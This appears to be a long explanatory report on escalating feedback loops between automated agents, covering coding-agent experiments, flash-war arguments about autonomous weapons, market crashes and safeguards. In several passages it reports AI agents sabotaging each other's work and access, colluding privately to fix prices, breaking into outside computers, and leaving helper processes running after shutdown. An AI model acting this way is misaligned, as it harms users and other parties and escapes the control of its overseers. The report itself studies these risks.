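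Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced clashing edits but hardly changed overall success. When an agent's first message included a plan, edits clashed in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. But agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that did not work together. One pair divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

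The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not been told. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26 per cent came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that its partner's plan will cause a clash. The partner replies that it will add the complete section anyway, including the first agent's part.

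That reply could easily look like sabotage to the first agent. Anthropic's agents drew that conclusion from similar evidence, but Khatua and colleagues describe coordination failures and no campaigns of attack. Their agents knew from the start that they had a partner, and they could talk to it. They also worked in separate copies of the code, so neither could have disabled the other's programs or account. The study therefore cannot show that compatible goals are enough to keep agents from attacking each other. Researchers would have to test that by giving agents compatible tasks on one shared machine, with the same administrator rights Anthropic's agents had.

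Some newer models may also avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and tracked their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few of these became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing much work on shared files. Putting one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the CEO having no power to cancel work or control budgets.

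## The argument that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of autonomous weapons escalating a fight against each other. The attacks reported so far have been on people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports that ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, and that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

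Automated weapons have also caused accidents. In 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a drone in a US Navy test escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. These were failures of one side's equipment, and no rival weapon responded.

The warning about a "flash war", a conflict that machines escalate before people can stop it, is a prediction based on reasoning, analogies with markets and a small amount of evidence from war games.

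### How the argument runs

The argument's best-known advocate is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He made it briefly in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and at more length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The argument depends on four claims.

**Rival autonomous weapons will meet.** Warships have had air defences that can fire automatically since at least the 1980s, because an incoming missile may leave a person too little time to react. Scharre expects machine control to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front. Armies that would rather keep people in charge may also adopt it for fear of being slower. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the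 United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions, but faster.

**Neither side will know the other's rules.** An army can test its own weapons, but Scharre points out that it doesn't know how they will interact with the enemy's. So neither army could tell in advance whether a clash would escalate or die down. Eisen had days to watch the booksellers' prices, but two armies' weapons might meet for the first time during a crisis.

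**The weapons will act faster than people can intervene.** Scharre compares future commanders to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't step in during play.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton note that a stock exchange can stop trading because it controls the market. No equivalent authority can halt both sides on a battlefield.

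Besides the four claims, the argument needs a gain above one, which means that each system must tend to answer an attack with a stronger one. Without this, all four claims could be true and not lead to war. For example, two air-defence systems that only shoot down whatever enters their own airspace could interact at great speed, with secret rules and no referee, and the shooting would still stop once no intruders were left.

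Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay from 2015, describes how automated network defences might start a war by accident. Country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and automatically attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in kind. Once the attacks pass a certain volume, a system might widen its retaliation to networks it had left alone. Officials who noticed would have trouble stopping, because whichever country stopped first would be exposed to the other's attacks. The essay adds that such counterattacks were not US policy and would be extremely difficult to carry out.

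Brown and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the system's objective. If a program is designed to maximise the chance of winning a battle, escalation may be its best immediate move, even though both sides end up worse off if both escalate. This is a reason to worry about how militaries specify objectives, but it doesn't show that they will choose such a narrow one.

### What the market cases contribute

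The Defense One article describes the $23 million textbook and the Flash Crash, then warns that autonomous weapons could form the same kind of loop. Scharre relies on the Flash Crash, as do Brown and colleagues. The textbook case supports the claim about secret rules, since neither seller's multiplier was dangerous alone. The Flash Crash better supports the claims about speed and the need for a halt.

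Both cases support the argument less than they first appear to. The booksellers' programs changed prices about once a day, so the owners had weeks to intervene and evidently were not looking, whereas armies in a crisis watch each other closely. Investigators still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash, but Defense One states as fact that interactions between automated trading systems caused it. Defense One also says that the fund told its program to sell as fast as possible, but the program tied its sales to trading volume. Brown and colleagues call high-frequency trading programs the "primary drivers" but concede that the definitive cause remains elusive.

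Advocates of the flash-war argument also cite a false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported five US missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more. He rang the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The incident supports keeping a person in the decision, but no American machine was responding to the Soviet one, so it doesn't show that machines escalate against each other in a feedback loop.

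### Richardson's arms-race equations

The mathematics of escalation between states is older than automated weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those stocks change. The other terms, all positive in the simplest case, have these meanings:

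- **ay and bx** are the responses to the rival. The larger a is, the faster the first country arms for a given stock on the other side.
- **mx and ny** are the restraining effects of cost and fatigue, which increase with a country's own stock.
- **g and h** are standing grievances or ambitions, which would lead each country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

The race settles when both rates of change are zero. Solving the equations for that point gives

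x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab)

y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab)

These are positive amounts only if mn is greater than ab. If ab is greater, the two countries cannot settle at any level, and both stocks keep growing.

The condition is another form of loop gain. If the second country held its stock fixed, each extra unit in that stock would eventually add a/m units to the first country's. Likewise, each extra unit in the first country's stock would add b/n units to the second's. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies a change by ab/(mn).

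For a stable example, let a = 0.5 and b = 1, with m and n both 1 and g and h both 10. The gain is 0.5, and the formulas give stocks of 30 and 40. For a runaway example, leave everything else alone and raise b to 3, so that the second country reacts three times as strongly. The gain is now 1.5. If both countries start with nothing, their stocks develop like this:

| Years | Stable: first country | Stable: second country | Runaway: first country | Runaway: second country |
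|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 30 | 66 | 156 |
| 10 | 28 | 38 | 266 | 646 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 2,776 | 6,793 |

The first country follows the same rule in both cases, but after twenty years it has over 90 times as many weapons in the runaway case, only because its rival reacts more strongly.

Above all, the model leaves out choice. Its coefficients never change, so neither government can negotiate, bluff, or see where the race is heading and decide to slow down. Richardson himself said the equations show what people would do if they did not stop to think. They therefore describe governments poorly, but they describe a weapon that applies a fixed rule fairly well. A goal-directed agent falls in between because it can change its response, but its objective may give it no reason to.

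The model's variables are also stocks of weapons, not levels of fighting. A gain above one predicts that the stocks will grow, but countries can accumulate weapons for decades without using them. Applying the equations to a flash war would mean treating x and y as rates of attack, measured over minutes. The restraining terms would then have to represent factors such as dwindling ammunition or orders to hold back, and nobody has measured their coefficients for real autonomous weapons.

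### RAND's war game

The most direct evidence comes from a war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. In a war game, people command imaginary forces through an invented crisis. In this one, the players fought a conventional conflict with both crewed and uncrewed systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

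The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, as the flash-war argument predicts. But the players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. A commander who hands control to a machine makes it harder to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. Any fighting that follows is only partly accidental, because someone chose to take the risk.

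Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between states, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A weapon that recognised threats but missed concessions would respond fully whenever the other side escalated but hardly at all when it backed down. Wong and colleagues suggest that crewed forces may also deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

The researchers call their work exploratory and recommend more games with other scenarios. One game can show how unintended escalation could happen, but not how often it would happen between real forces. The players had no lives at stake. The machines in a war game are also imaginary, so someone has to decide how they react, and the outcome depends partly on that decision, as it did in Aldrich and colleagues' simulated market.

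Other RAND researchers are more doubtful about the overall danger. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which a RAND newsletter summarises, Burdette, Mueller and colleagues examine six ways AI could cause a major war and conclude that it probably won't.

### Weapons run out, and take time to arrive

High-frequency traders in the Flash Crash could resell the same contracts repeatedly within 14 seconds, but an army can fire each missile only once.

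If each side has 60 missiles and answers every volley with one twice as large, the volleys contain 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 missiles. The next would need 64, but the side due to fire has only 39 left. If a missile takes six minutes to arrive and each side waits for the previous volley to land, the six volleys last 36 minutes. That is long enough for a commander to notice and make a phone call, which nobody could do in 14 seconds.

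However, 63 missiles may be enough to start a war that people then continue deliberately. Systems that respond when they detect a launch, rather than an impact, would also finish much sooner. And the objection hardly applies to cyberattacks, which arrive almost at once and use up no ammunition. If a flash war is possible, it is more likely to begin on computer networks than at sea between two fleets with a few dozen missiles each.

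### Commanders can refuse to delegate

Trading firms gave their programs control because trades were too quick for people, but military officers have more reason to hesitate. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers commonly say they want humans in control, although official policy does not require a person in every decision. Navies and armies have had automatic air defences for decades but have not used the automatic modes widely in combat. Arab News quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

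Scharre answers that an army may abandon its preferences when it faces a faster enemy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, has a similar worry about battlefield incentives. But speed is useful only if the decisions are good enough, and deciding to shoot down a missile is much simpler than deciding to start an attack. An army could automate missile defense and leave the decision to attack to people.

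Human approval may also become a formality. Brown and colleagues give the example of a system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border, and proposes several responses. A commander with minutes to decide could not check the report and would probably accept one of the proposed responses. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools now take seconds to do work that once took hours or days. A person who approves the result that quickly may not have had time to judge it.

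### People make mistakes too

An automated weapon may sometimes be less likely to start a war than a frightened crew. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, after mistaking it for an attacking aircraft. Petrov told the BBC that his superiors were lucky he was on shift. Brown and colleagues say that people's decisions to sell made the Flash Crash worse.

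Defense One accepts that people make mistakes but argues that keeping them involved gives them a chance to stop one tragedy from becoming a catastrophe. A crew that has shot down the wrong aircraft can realise its mistake and stop, whereas two automated systems may have exchanged several more attacks in the same time.

Scharre also doubts that machines can follow orders that people handle well, such as permission to defend yourself without starting a war. The interviewer objected that a language model might be trained to be cautious and to know what was at stake, and Scharre did not rule this out. The criticism of fixed rules would not apply to a weapon that could reason about the consequences, but its owners would have more trouble predicting what it would do.

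### Lindsay's objection about institutions

Jon Lindsay questions whether armies can automate war as completely as the argument supposes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay describes AI as automated prediction, which works only when organisations also supply good data and clear judgements about what they want. Businesses can often supply both because laws, shared standards and routine transactions make their world fairly regular. War disrupts all of these. Lindsay also sees an irony in forecasts of machine-speed war, because machine learning works best on problems that change slowly. If AI did make war change faster, it would undermine the conditions it needs.

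In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. He argued that programmers could not write reliable software for targets and decoys whose characteristics they would learn only in battle, and that nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Programmers usually made military software reliable by fixing it in the field, but he expected a missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes, which would be too short for repairs.

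Lindsay argues that more automation makes armies depend more on people to supply data, repair systems and decide what the predictions are for, and that its most likely uses are administrative. Lindsay also expects an enemy facing automated forces to avoid them and fight somewhere else, or to fight in a way they weren't trained for. If so, rival swarms might rarely meet, which would weaken the flash-war argument, since it starts by assuming that they do.

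If Lindsay is right, the market analogy is weaker, because exchanges are among the most orderly and well-recorded human institutions. But an army can deploy a weapon that doesn't work well. Parnas's reasons for expecting missile-defence software to fail are also reasons to expect accidents if a government used it anyway. Lindsay accepts that air defences and some drones already have fully automated modes, and calls escalation through excessive speed an important concern. Those weapons do a narrow, well-defined job, and they are the ones most likely to face each other across a border. So Lindsay's objection is a strong reason to doubt that machines will fight an entire war, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could start one.

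### Human approval and battlefield circuit breakers

The simplest remedy is to require a person's approval before a weapon attacks, or at least before it widens a fight. One side can adopt this rule alone, just as either bookseller could have stopped the spiral with a price cap. But an army that pauses while its enemy continues may lose the battle, whereas a bookseller loses nothing by stopping at $200. Approval is therefore easiest to keep for decisions that can wait, such as attacking a new kind of target, and hardest for defence against incoming missiles.

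Brown and colleagues propose a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every military AI system on both sides. The treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. When the measure rose too fast, the systems would suspend or reduce attacks but keep surveillance running so that commanders could see what was happening.

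They admit that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the threshold, and that defenders could suffer short-term defeats. They think a better measure and some allowance for proportionate defence would reduce the problem. Enforcement would also be difficult. A stock exchange halts trading itself, but each government would install the breaker in its own weapons, and a rival would have to trust that the software did what the treaty required.

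International rules are still some way off. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group had no mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Of these measures, the ban on unpredictable weapons is the most relevant to the risk of a flash war, but a weapon that behaves predictably in tests can still form a feedback loop with an unfamiliar one.

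About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a measure.

### Incident agreements and the US–China channel

States that cannot agree on which weapons to ban can still agree on how to handle an accident. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea that barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships and required them to meet regularly to discuss incidents. A similar agreement for autonomous weapons could keep drones a certain distance apart, or require vessels to signal when they have no crew. Such rules lower the chance that two systems meet, and neither side has to reveal its software.

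The closest thing to such an agreement is a channel that the United States and China announced after a summit in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China referred to "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits.

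The announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would share, the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still establishing the channel, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development.

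Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly thinking of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. It is unclear whether a clash between autonomous weapons would qualify, though the published wording does not exclude it.

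A message between governments could not interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when one government can say that its weapon malfunctioned and that it has switched it off. The other government then has to decide whether to believe this, knowing that a deliberate attacker might say the same thing.

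## What the cases share and where they differ

The loops described so far lasted from 13 seconds to two and a half years. Some wasted a few edits, and others moved billions of dollars.

| Case | What came back to each agent | Grew or persisted | Speed | Did goals conflict? | Who bore the cost | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon textbook, 2011 | The rival's price | Grew 27% a round | One round a day | Only as rivals for a sale | The sellers, slightly | Evidently a person at one seller |
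| Wikipedia bots such as Mathbot | Its own edit, undone | Persisted | Hours to weeks a round | No, but their rules clashed | Volunteers | A developer, once someone complained |
| Ash and Flux's relay | The other's message | Persisted | Nine days or more in all | No | The agents' owner | Nothing before the researchers wrote it up |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Falling prices, perhaps volume | Grew | Minutes, then seconds | Yes, as traders | People who sold near the bottom | Disputed |
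| Sterling, 2016 | Falling prices | Grew | 38 seconds | Yes, as traders | People who sold near the bottom | Perhaps a lack of further sellers |
| Crypto cascade, 2025 | Falling prices | Amplified a shock, perhaps without running away | Minutes | Yes, as traders | Borrowers, and winners whose positions exchanges closed | Not established |
| Free Coin bidding, 2018 | The rival's bid | Grew | About three bids a second from each bot | Yes | The losing bidder | The next block |
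| Speculative bots on Base | Lower returns per attempt | Grew towards a level | A block every two seconds | Yes | Other users | Poor returns and higher fees |
| Anthropic's job queue | Refused requests | Unclear | 30 requests a second | Only over slots | The system's operator | Not reported |
| Language-model sellers | The rival's price | Rose, then usually settled | One price a period | Partly | Buyers | The most that buyers would pay |
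| Anthropic's coding agents | Overwritten work, lost access | Grew | Up to four hours | Yes, by design | Users whose version lost | A lockout, a truce or the time limit |

These loops are on record because someone noticed them or created them on purpose, so they reveal little about how often loops form.

Duration is a poor guide to how many rounds a loop has completed. The Free Coin bots exchanged about 42 rounds of bids in 13 seconds, and the booksellers probably needed about 51 rounds over seven weeks. Mathbot and FrescoBot completed only about 20, but their loop lasted two and a half years because nobody was watching it.

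In most of the cases, at least some of the harm fell on people who owned none of the agents, which gave the owners less reason to look for the problem. Among the loops that kept growing, only the coding agents ever stopped the loop themselves.

### Three mechanisms

The cases are easier to sort by asking what an owner would do after learning exactly how the loop worked.

**Fixed rules whose combined gain exceeds one.** The owner would stop the loop, and could do so alone. This category covers the textbook and email programs that send two replies to every message. Mathbot and FrescoBot are a borderline case because their loop had a gain of exactly one. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes a human version at a dinner party. The host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate, so the host kept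 serving and the guest kept eating. The loop ended when one of the authors, who was also at the table, explained each custom to the other person.

**Sensible rivalry with a harmful total.** Here the owner would carry on, because stopping alone means losing. The Free Coin bidders, the bots on Base and probably the agents in the job queue belong in this group. A standard model of a contest shows why understanding the problem doesn't solve it. Suppose N agents compete for a prize worth R, and each receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending. An agent that spends e while the others together spend E makes a profit of

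R · e/(e + E) − e

Spending a little more stops being worthwhile when the extra return equals the extra cost:

R · E/(e + E)² = 1

If all N agents spend the same amount, each spends R(N − 1)/N², where R is the prize, for a total of R(N − 1)/N. With a prize of 100, two agents spend 25 each and use up half of it. Ten agents spend 9 each and use up 90, which leaves each with a profit of 1. If all ten halved their spending, each would make 5.5. But if only one did, it would make about 0.76.

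Spending in this model settles below the value of the prize, so the rivalry is wasteful but doesn't keep escalating. Real bidders can spend more than the model predicts, as the Free Coin bots did, and the model leaves out the harm to bystanders.

Anthropic's coding agents are the only clear example of agents that pursue incompatible goals and can invent new moves. An agent's owner would want the other agents to give way. No single quantity describes the agents' conflict, so capping one wouldn't have ended it, and an agent barred from one move could have tried another.

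The language-model sellers don't fit well into any of these groups. Each did what was profitable, as in a rivalry, but buyers were worse off because the sellers had stopped competing.

### Sorting the Flash Crash

The Flash Crash is hard to place in this scheme because it has features of the first two mechanisms. Stop-loss orders and the fund's 9 per cent rule were fixed rules. But the traders who sold or withdrew as prices fell were protecting themselves, which made sense for each trader even though the combined effect was harmful.

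These two mechanisms probably worked in sequence. As buyers left, the gain rose for every rule that sold when prices fell, and by the last 15 seconds before the pause it had probably passed one. The buyers' withdrawals were sensible, but they made ordinary selling rules dangerous, so the classification fits stages of the crash better than the whole event.

Incompatible goals add little to the explanation. The traders were rivals, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell, so there is no sign that their programs invented new tactics.

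This account also suggests that a trading halt interrupts the fixed rules, but that frightened buyers have no reason to return unless something changes during the pause. If the faulty price feed that Aldrich and colleagues identified was the main cause, the crash was largely a technical failure that none of the three mechanisms describes.

### How other researchers classify these failures

Hammond and colleagues start from the agents' goals and from whether people want them to cooperate. They distinguish three failures:

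- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

Under this scheme, the Wikipedia bots miscoordinated and the language-model sellers colluded. The scheme classifies the sellers better than the three mechanisms do. However, it counts both the booksellers' programs and the coding agents as conflicts, even though a $200 price cap would have stopped the booksellers' programs and no fix that simple would have stopped the coding agents. Hammond and colleagues treat feedback loops separately, as a condition that can contribute to any of these failures.

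Gabriel and colleagues focus on how the process unfolds. Their term "runaway processes" helps people recognise that something is feeding on itself, but it doesn't help them identify whose behaviour would have to change.

Chiodo and Müller use the term "algorithmic collision" for harmful interactions between programs, especially when the programs or their owners don't know about one another. The term fits the booksellers better than the Ethereum bidders, who knew they had rivals. It also covers much more than feedback loops. In one example, two driverless cars swerve towards the same side of the road to avoid a head-on crash. In another, several electricity companies each work out that 2 a.m. is the cheapest time to run their customers' appliances, and the grid fails when they all switch on together. Neither example requires a feedback loop, because the cars could collide on their first move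 and the appliances would be responding to a common signal.

Some accounts also include Knight Capital, even though its router needed no response from another firm's program. They say a spoofing trader partly triggered the Flash Crash, although Aldrich and colleagues' estimates make it very unlikely that the spoofing directly affected the price.

Reid and colleagues ask who has authority over the agents. One organisation may control them all, several may share a platform with common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The answer helps a lot in identifying who can stop a loop, but does little to explain why it grows. In one of their examples, shopping agents compare insurers. One insurer's small price cut brings a rush of customers, the insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price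 too.

Some experts doubt that interactions between agents should count as a separate risk. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls them "more a catalyst of other risks". This fits the Flash Crash, which began in an already nervous market, but not the textbook case, where neither rule caused a problem until the two interacted.

### Perrow's normal accidents

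The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it had closed, and the confused operators cut back the emergency cooling water.

Perrow compared systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little room to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents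 "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow's theory fits the Flash Crash and the sterling crash, in which thousands of programs interacted within seconds. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. The pause in sterling futures may be an example, since it removed the prices that many automated market makers relied on.

But the theory explains little about the textbook, which involved two multiplications a day and left plenty of time to intervene. A loop's gain can exceed one even in a very simple system.

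The main objection to Perrow comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which had very few serious accidents even though their work was complex and tightly coupled. They attributed this to backups, constant training and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flights. If they are right, good organisation can prevent accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

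The dispute is hard to settle because a long run without a disaster is compatible with both views. The political scientist Scott Sagan supported Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) after finding a series of near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons. Critics complain that nobody has a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after it fails.

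The remedies in the Berkeley research are of limited use for agents with different owners, because they depend on an organisation that can train everyone and give someone the right to stop the work. Wikipedia has a similar arrangement, since any administrator can block a faulty bot, but the two booksellers had none with each other.

### Whether more capable agents would make things worse

More capable agents might produce worse loops because they have more possible moves, they may act faster, and many of them will be alike.

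The coding agents are the main evidence on how having **more possible moves** affects a conflict. They could do harm in many more ways than a bookseller's script could, but they could also apologise and agree to a truce. A larger choice of moves can therefore end a fight as well as worsen it.

The market crashes are evidence about the effects of greater speed. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. However, speed does not always come from capability. The coding agents got much of their speed from the simple scripts they left running.

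The job queue case suggests that **similar agents may act alike**, because the agents all began flooding the queue at about the same time. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Chance would produce some of that agreement if the questions had only a few possible answers. Similarity may also have helped the coding agents reach truces, so it probably makes a group's behaviour more uniform, for better or worse.

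Some theory supports the pessimistic view. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning reliably finds the best strategy for one agent under modest conditions, but may cycle through strategies without settling on one when several agents use it. In some mathematical models, unpredictable behaviour becomes normal as more agents join. These results mostly come from small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems.

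The case for optimism is that a capable agent can notice a loop, talk to the other agents and stop. Some evidence supports each step, but each can also fail.

Noticing the loop helped the coding agents reach their truces. Ash and Flux also ended one confused conversation by themselves, but they did not end the relay that a person had told them to keep going. Noticing is of little use when agents benefit from continuing. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it.

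Talking made truces possible in the coding experiment, but Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to fix prices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents escalated by cooperating against an outsider.

Deciding to stop a loop may not end it. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down an agent, any helper agents it started may keep running unnoticed, much like the coding agents' scripts.

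Greater capability should therefore help most when the loop comes from fixed rules that nobody wants to defend. An agent that understood what a textbook was would probably question a price of $23 million. Capability helps least with rivalry, because a more capable competitor may find the profitable tactic sooner. When agents have incompatible goals, it could either help or make the conflict worse, as the truces that followed a lockout suggest.

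None of this evidence involves weapons, and the best of it comes from one company's tests of its own models. It justifies warning that capable agents can escalate, but not predicting that they usually will.

### Safeguards when agents have different owners

Outside stock exchanges, who can impose a safeguard depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three settings the agents are in.

| Safeguard | An owner acting alone | The operator of a shared platform | Agents on the open internet |
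|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values and rates | Can limit its own agents | Can limit every participant | Each service can limit its own visitors |
| A single owner for a shared resource | Only if it already owns it | Can hold the resource and divide it up | Users must agree to create one |
| Identification of agents | Can label its own agents | Can refuse unlabelled agents | Voluntary standards, or national law |
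| A person to contact | Can name one | Can require one | Voluntary, or national law |

Limits on values are the easiest to adopt because they often work even if only one side has them, and a price cap or a turn limit does its owner little harm. Limits on speed are harder to adopt because an owner who slows its own agent in a contest gives rivals the advantage, so whoever runs the queue or platform has to slow all the agents.

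Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect in the market. This gives people time to react, but stale information can cause swings. They also want platforms to keep secret the trigger for an automatic halt on a shared resource, so that agents can't exploit it. But honest owners can't plan around a secret limit, and stock exchanges publish theirs. Hammond and colleagues propose other limits. For example, a regulator could stagger updates so that learning agents don't all change at once, or return agents to an earlier strategy when their behaviour passes a threshold.

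**A single owner** removes the contest by deciding who gets what. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent makes as many requests as help its own task, and the allowance runs out early. Whoever owns the allowance can give each agent a quota. Wikidata's central record served a similar purpose for Wikipedia's language links. But independent owners may not want to hand over control, and the new owner may exploit that control, much as Ethereum's miners profited from deciding the order of transactions.

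**Identification** lets an agent or its owner find out what the agent is interacting with. The label on automatic emails is a simple example. Reid and colleagues want platforms to tie each agent to a person or organisation that others can verify, and to keep a shared record that no participant can secretly alter. On the open internet, nobody can issue identities to every agent, and one owner can pose as many different owners. In markets, agents that recognise one another may also find it easier to collude.

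Chiodo and Müller propose public registers of the most important automated systems. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190. Registering 10 per cent of a large number of systems would reduce the number of pairs in which both are hidden by 19 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This calculation gives all pairs equal importance, though most programs never interact. A register of government systems, for example, would not have revealed either bookseller's rule. Chiodo and Müller recognise that companies would object to disclosing trade secrets, so they would register only systems above some threshold of size or risk.

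Having a person to contact ended several of the Wikipedia loops and might have ended the coding agents' fights. That person needs to be able to switch the agent off and to respond faster than the damage grows. This is realistic for a loop that takes days, but one that takes seconds needs an automatic limit.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) argues that developers have a significant responsibility to detect and dampen these interactions. Chiodo and Müller would back this duty with licences that a government could withdraw from developers whose programs caused harm. A government can enforce such a rule on companies in its jurisdiction, but it can't make an anonymous owner abroad answer a message.
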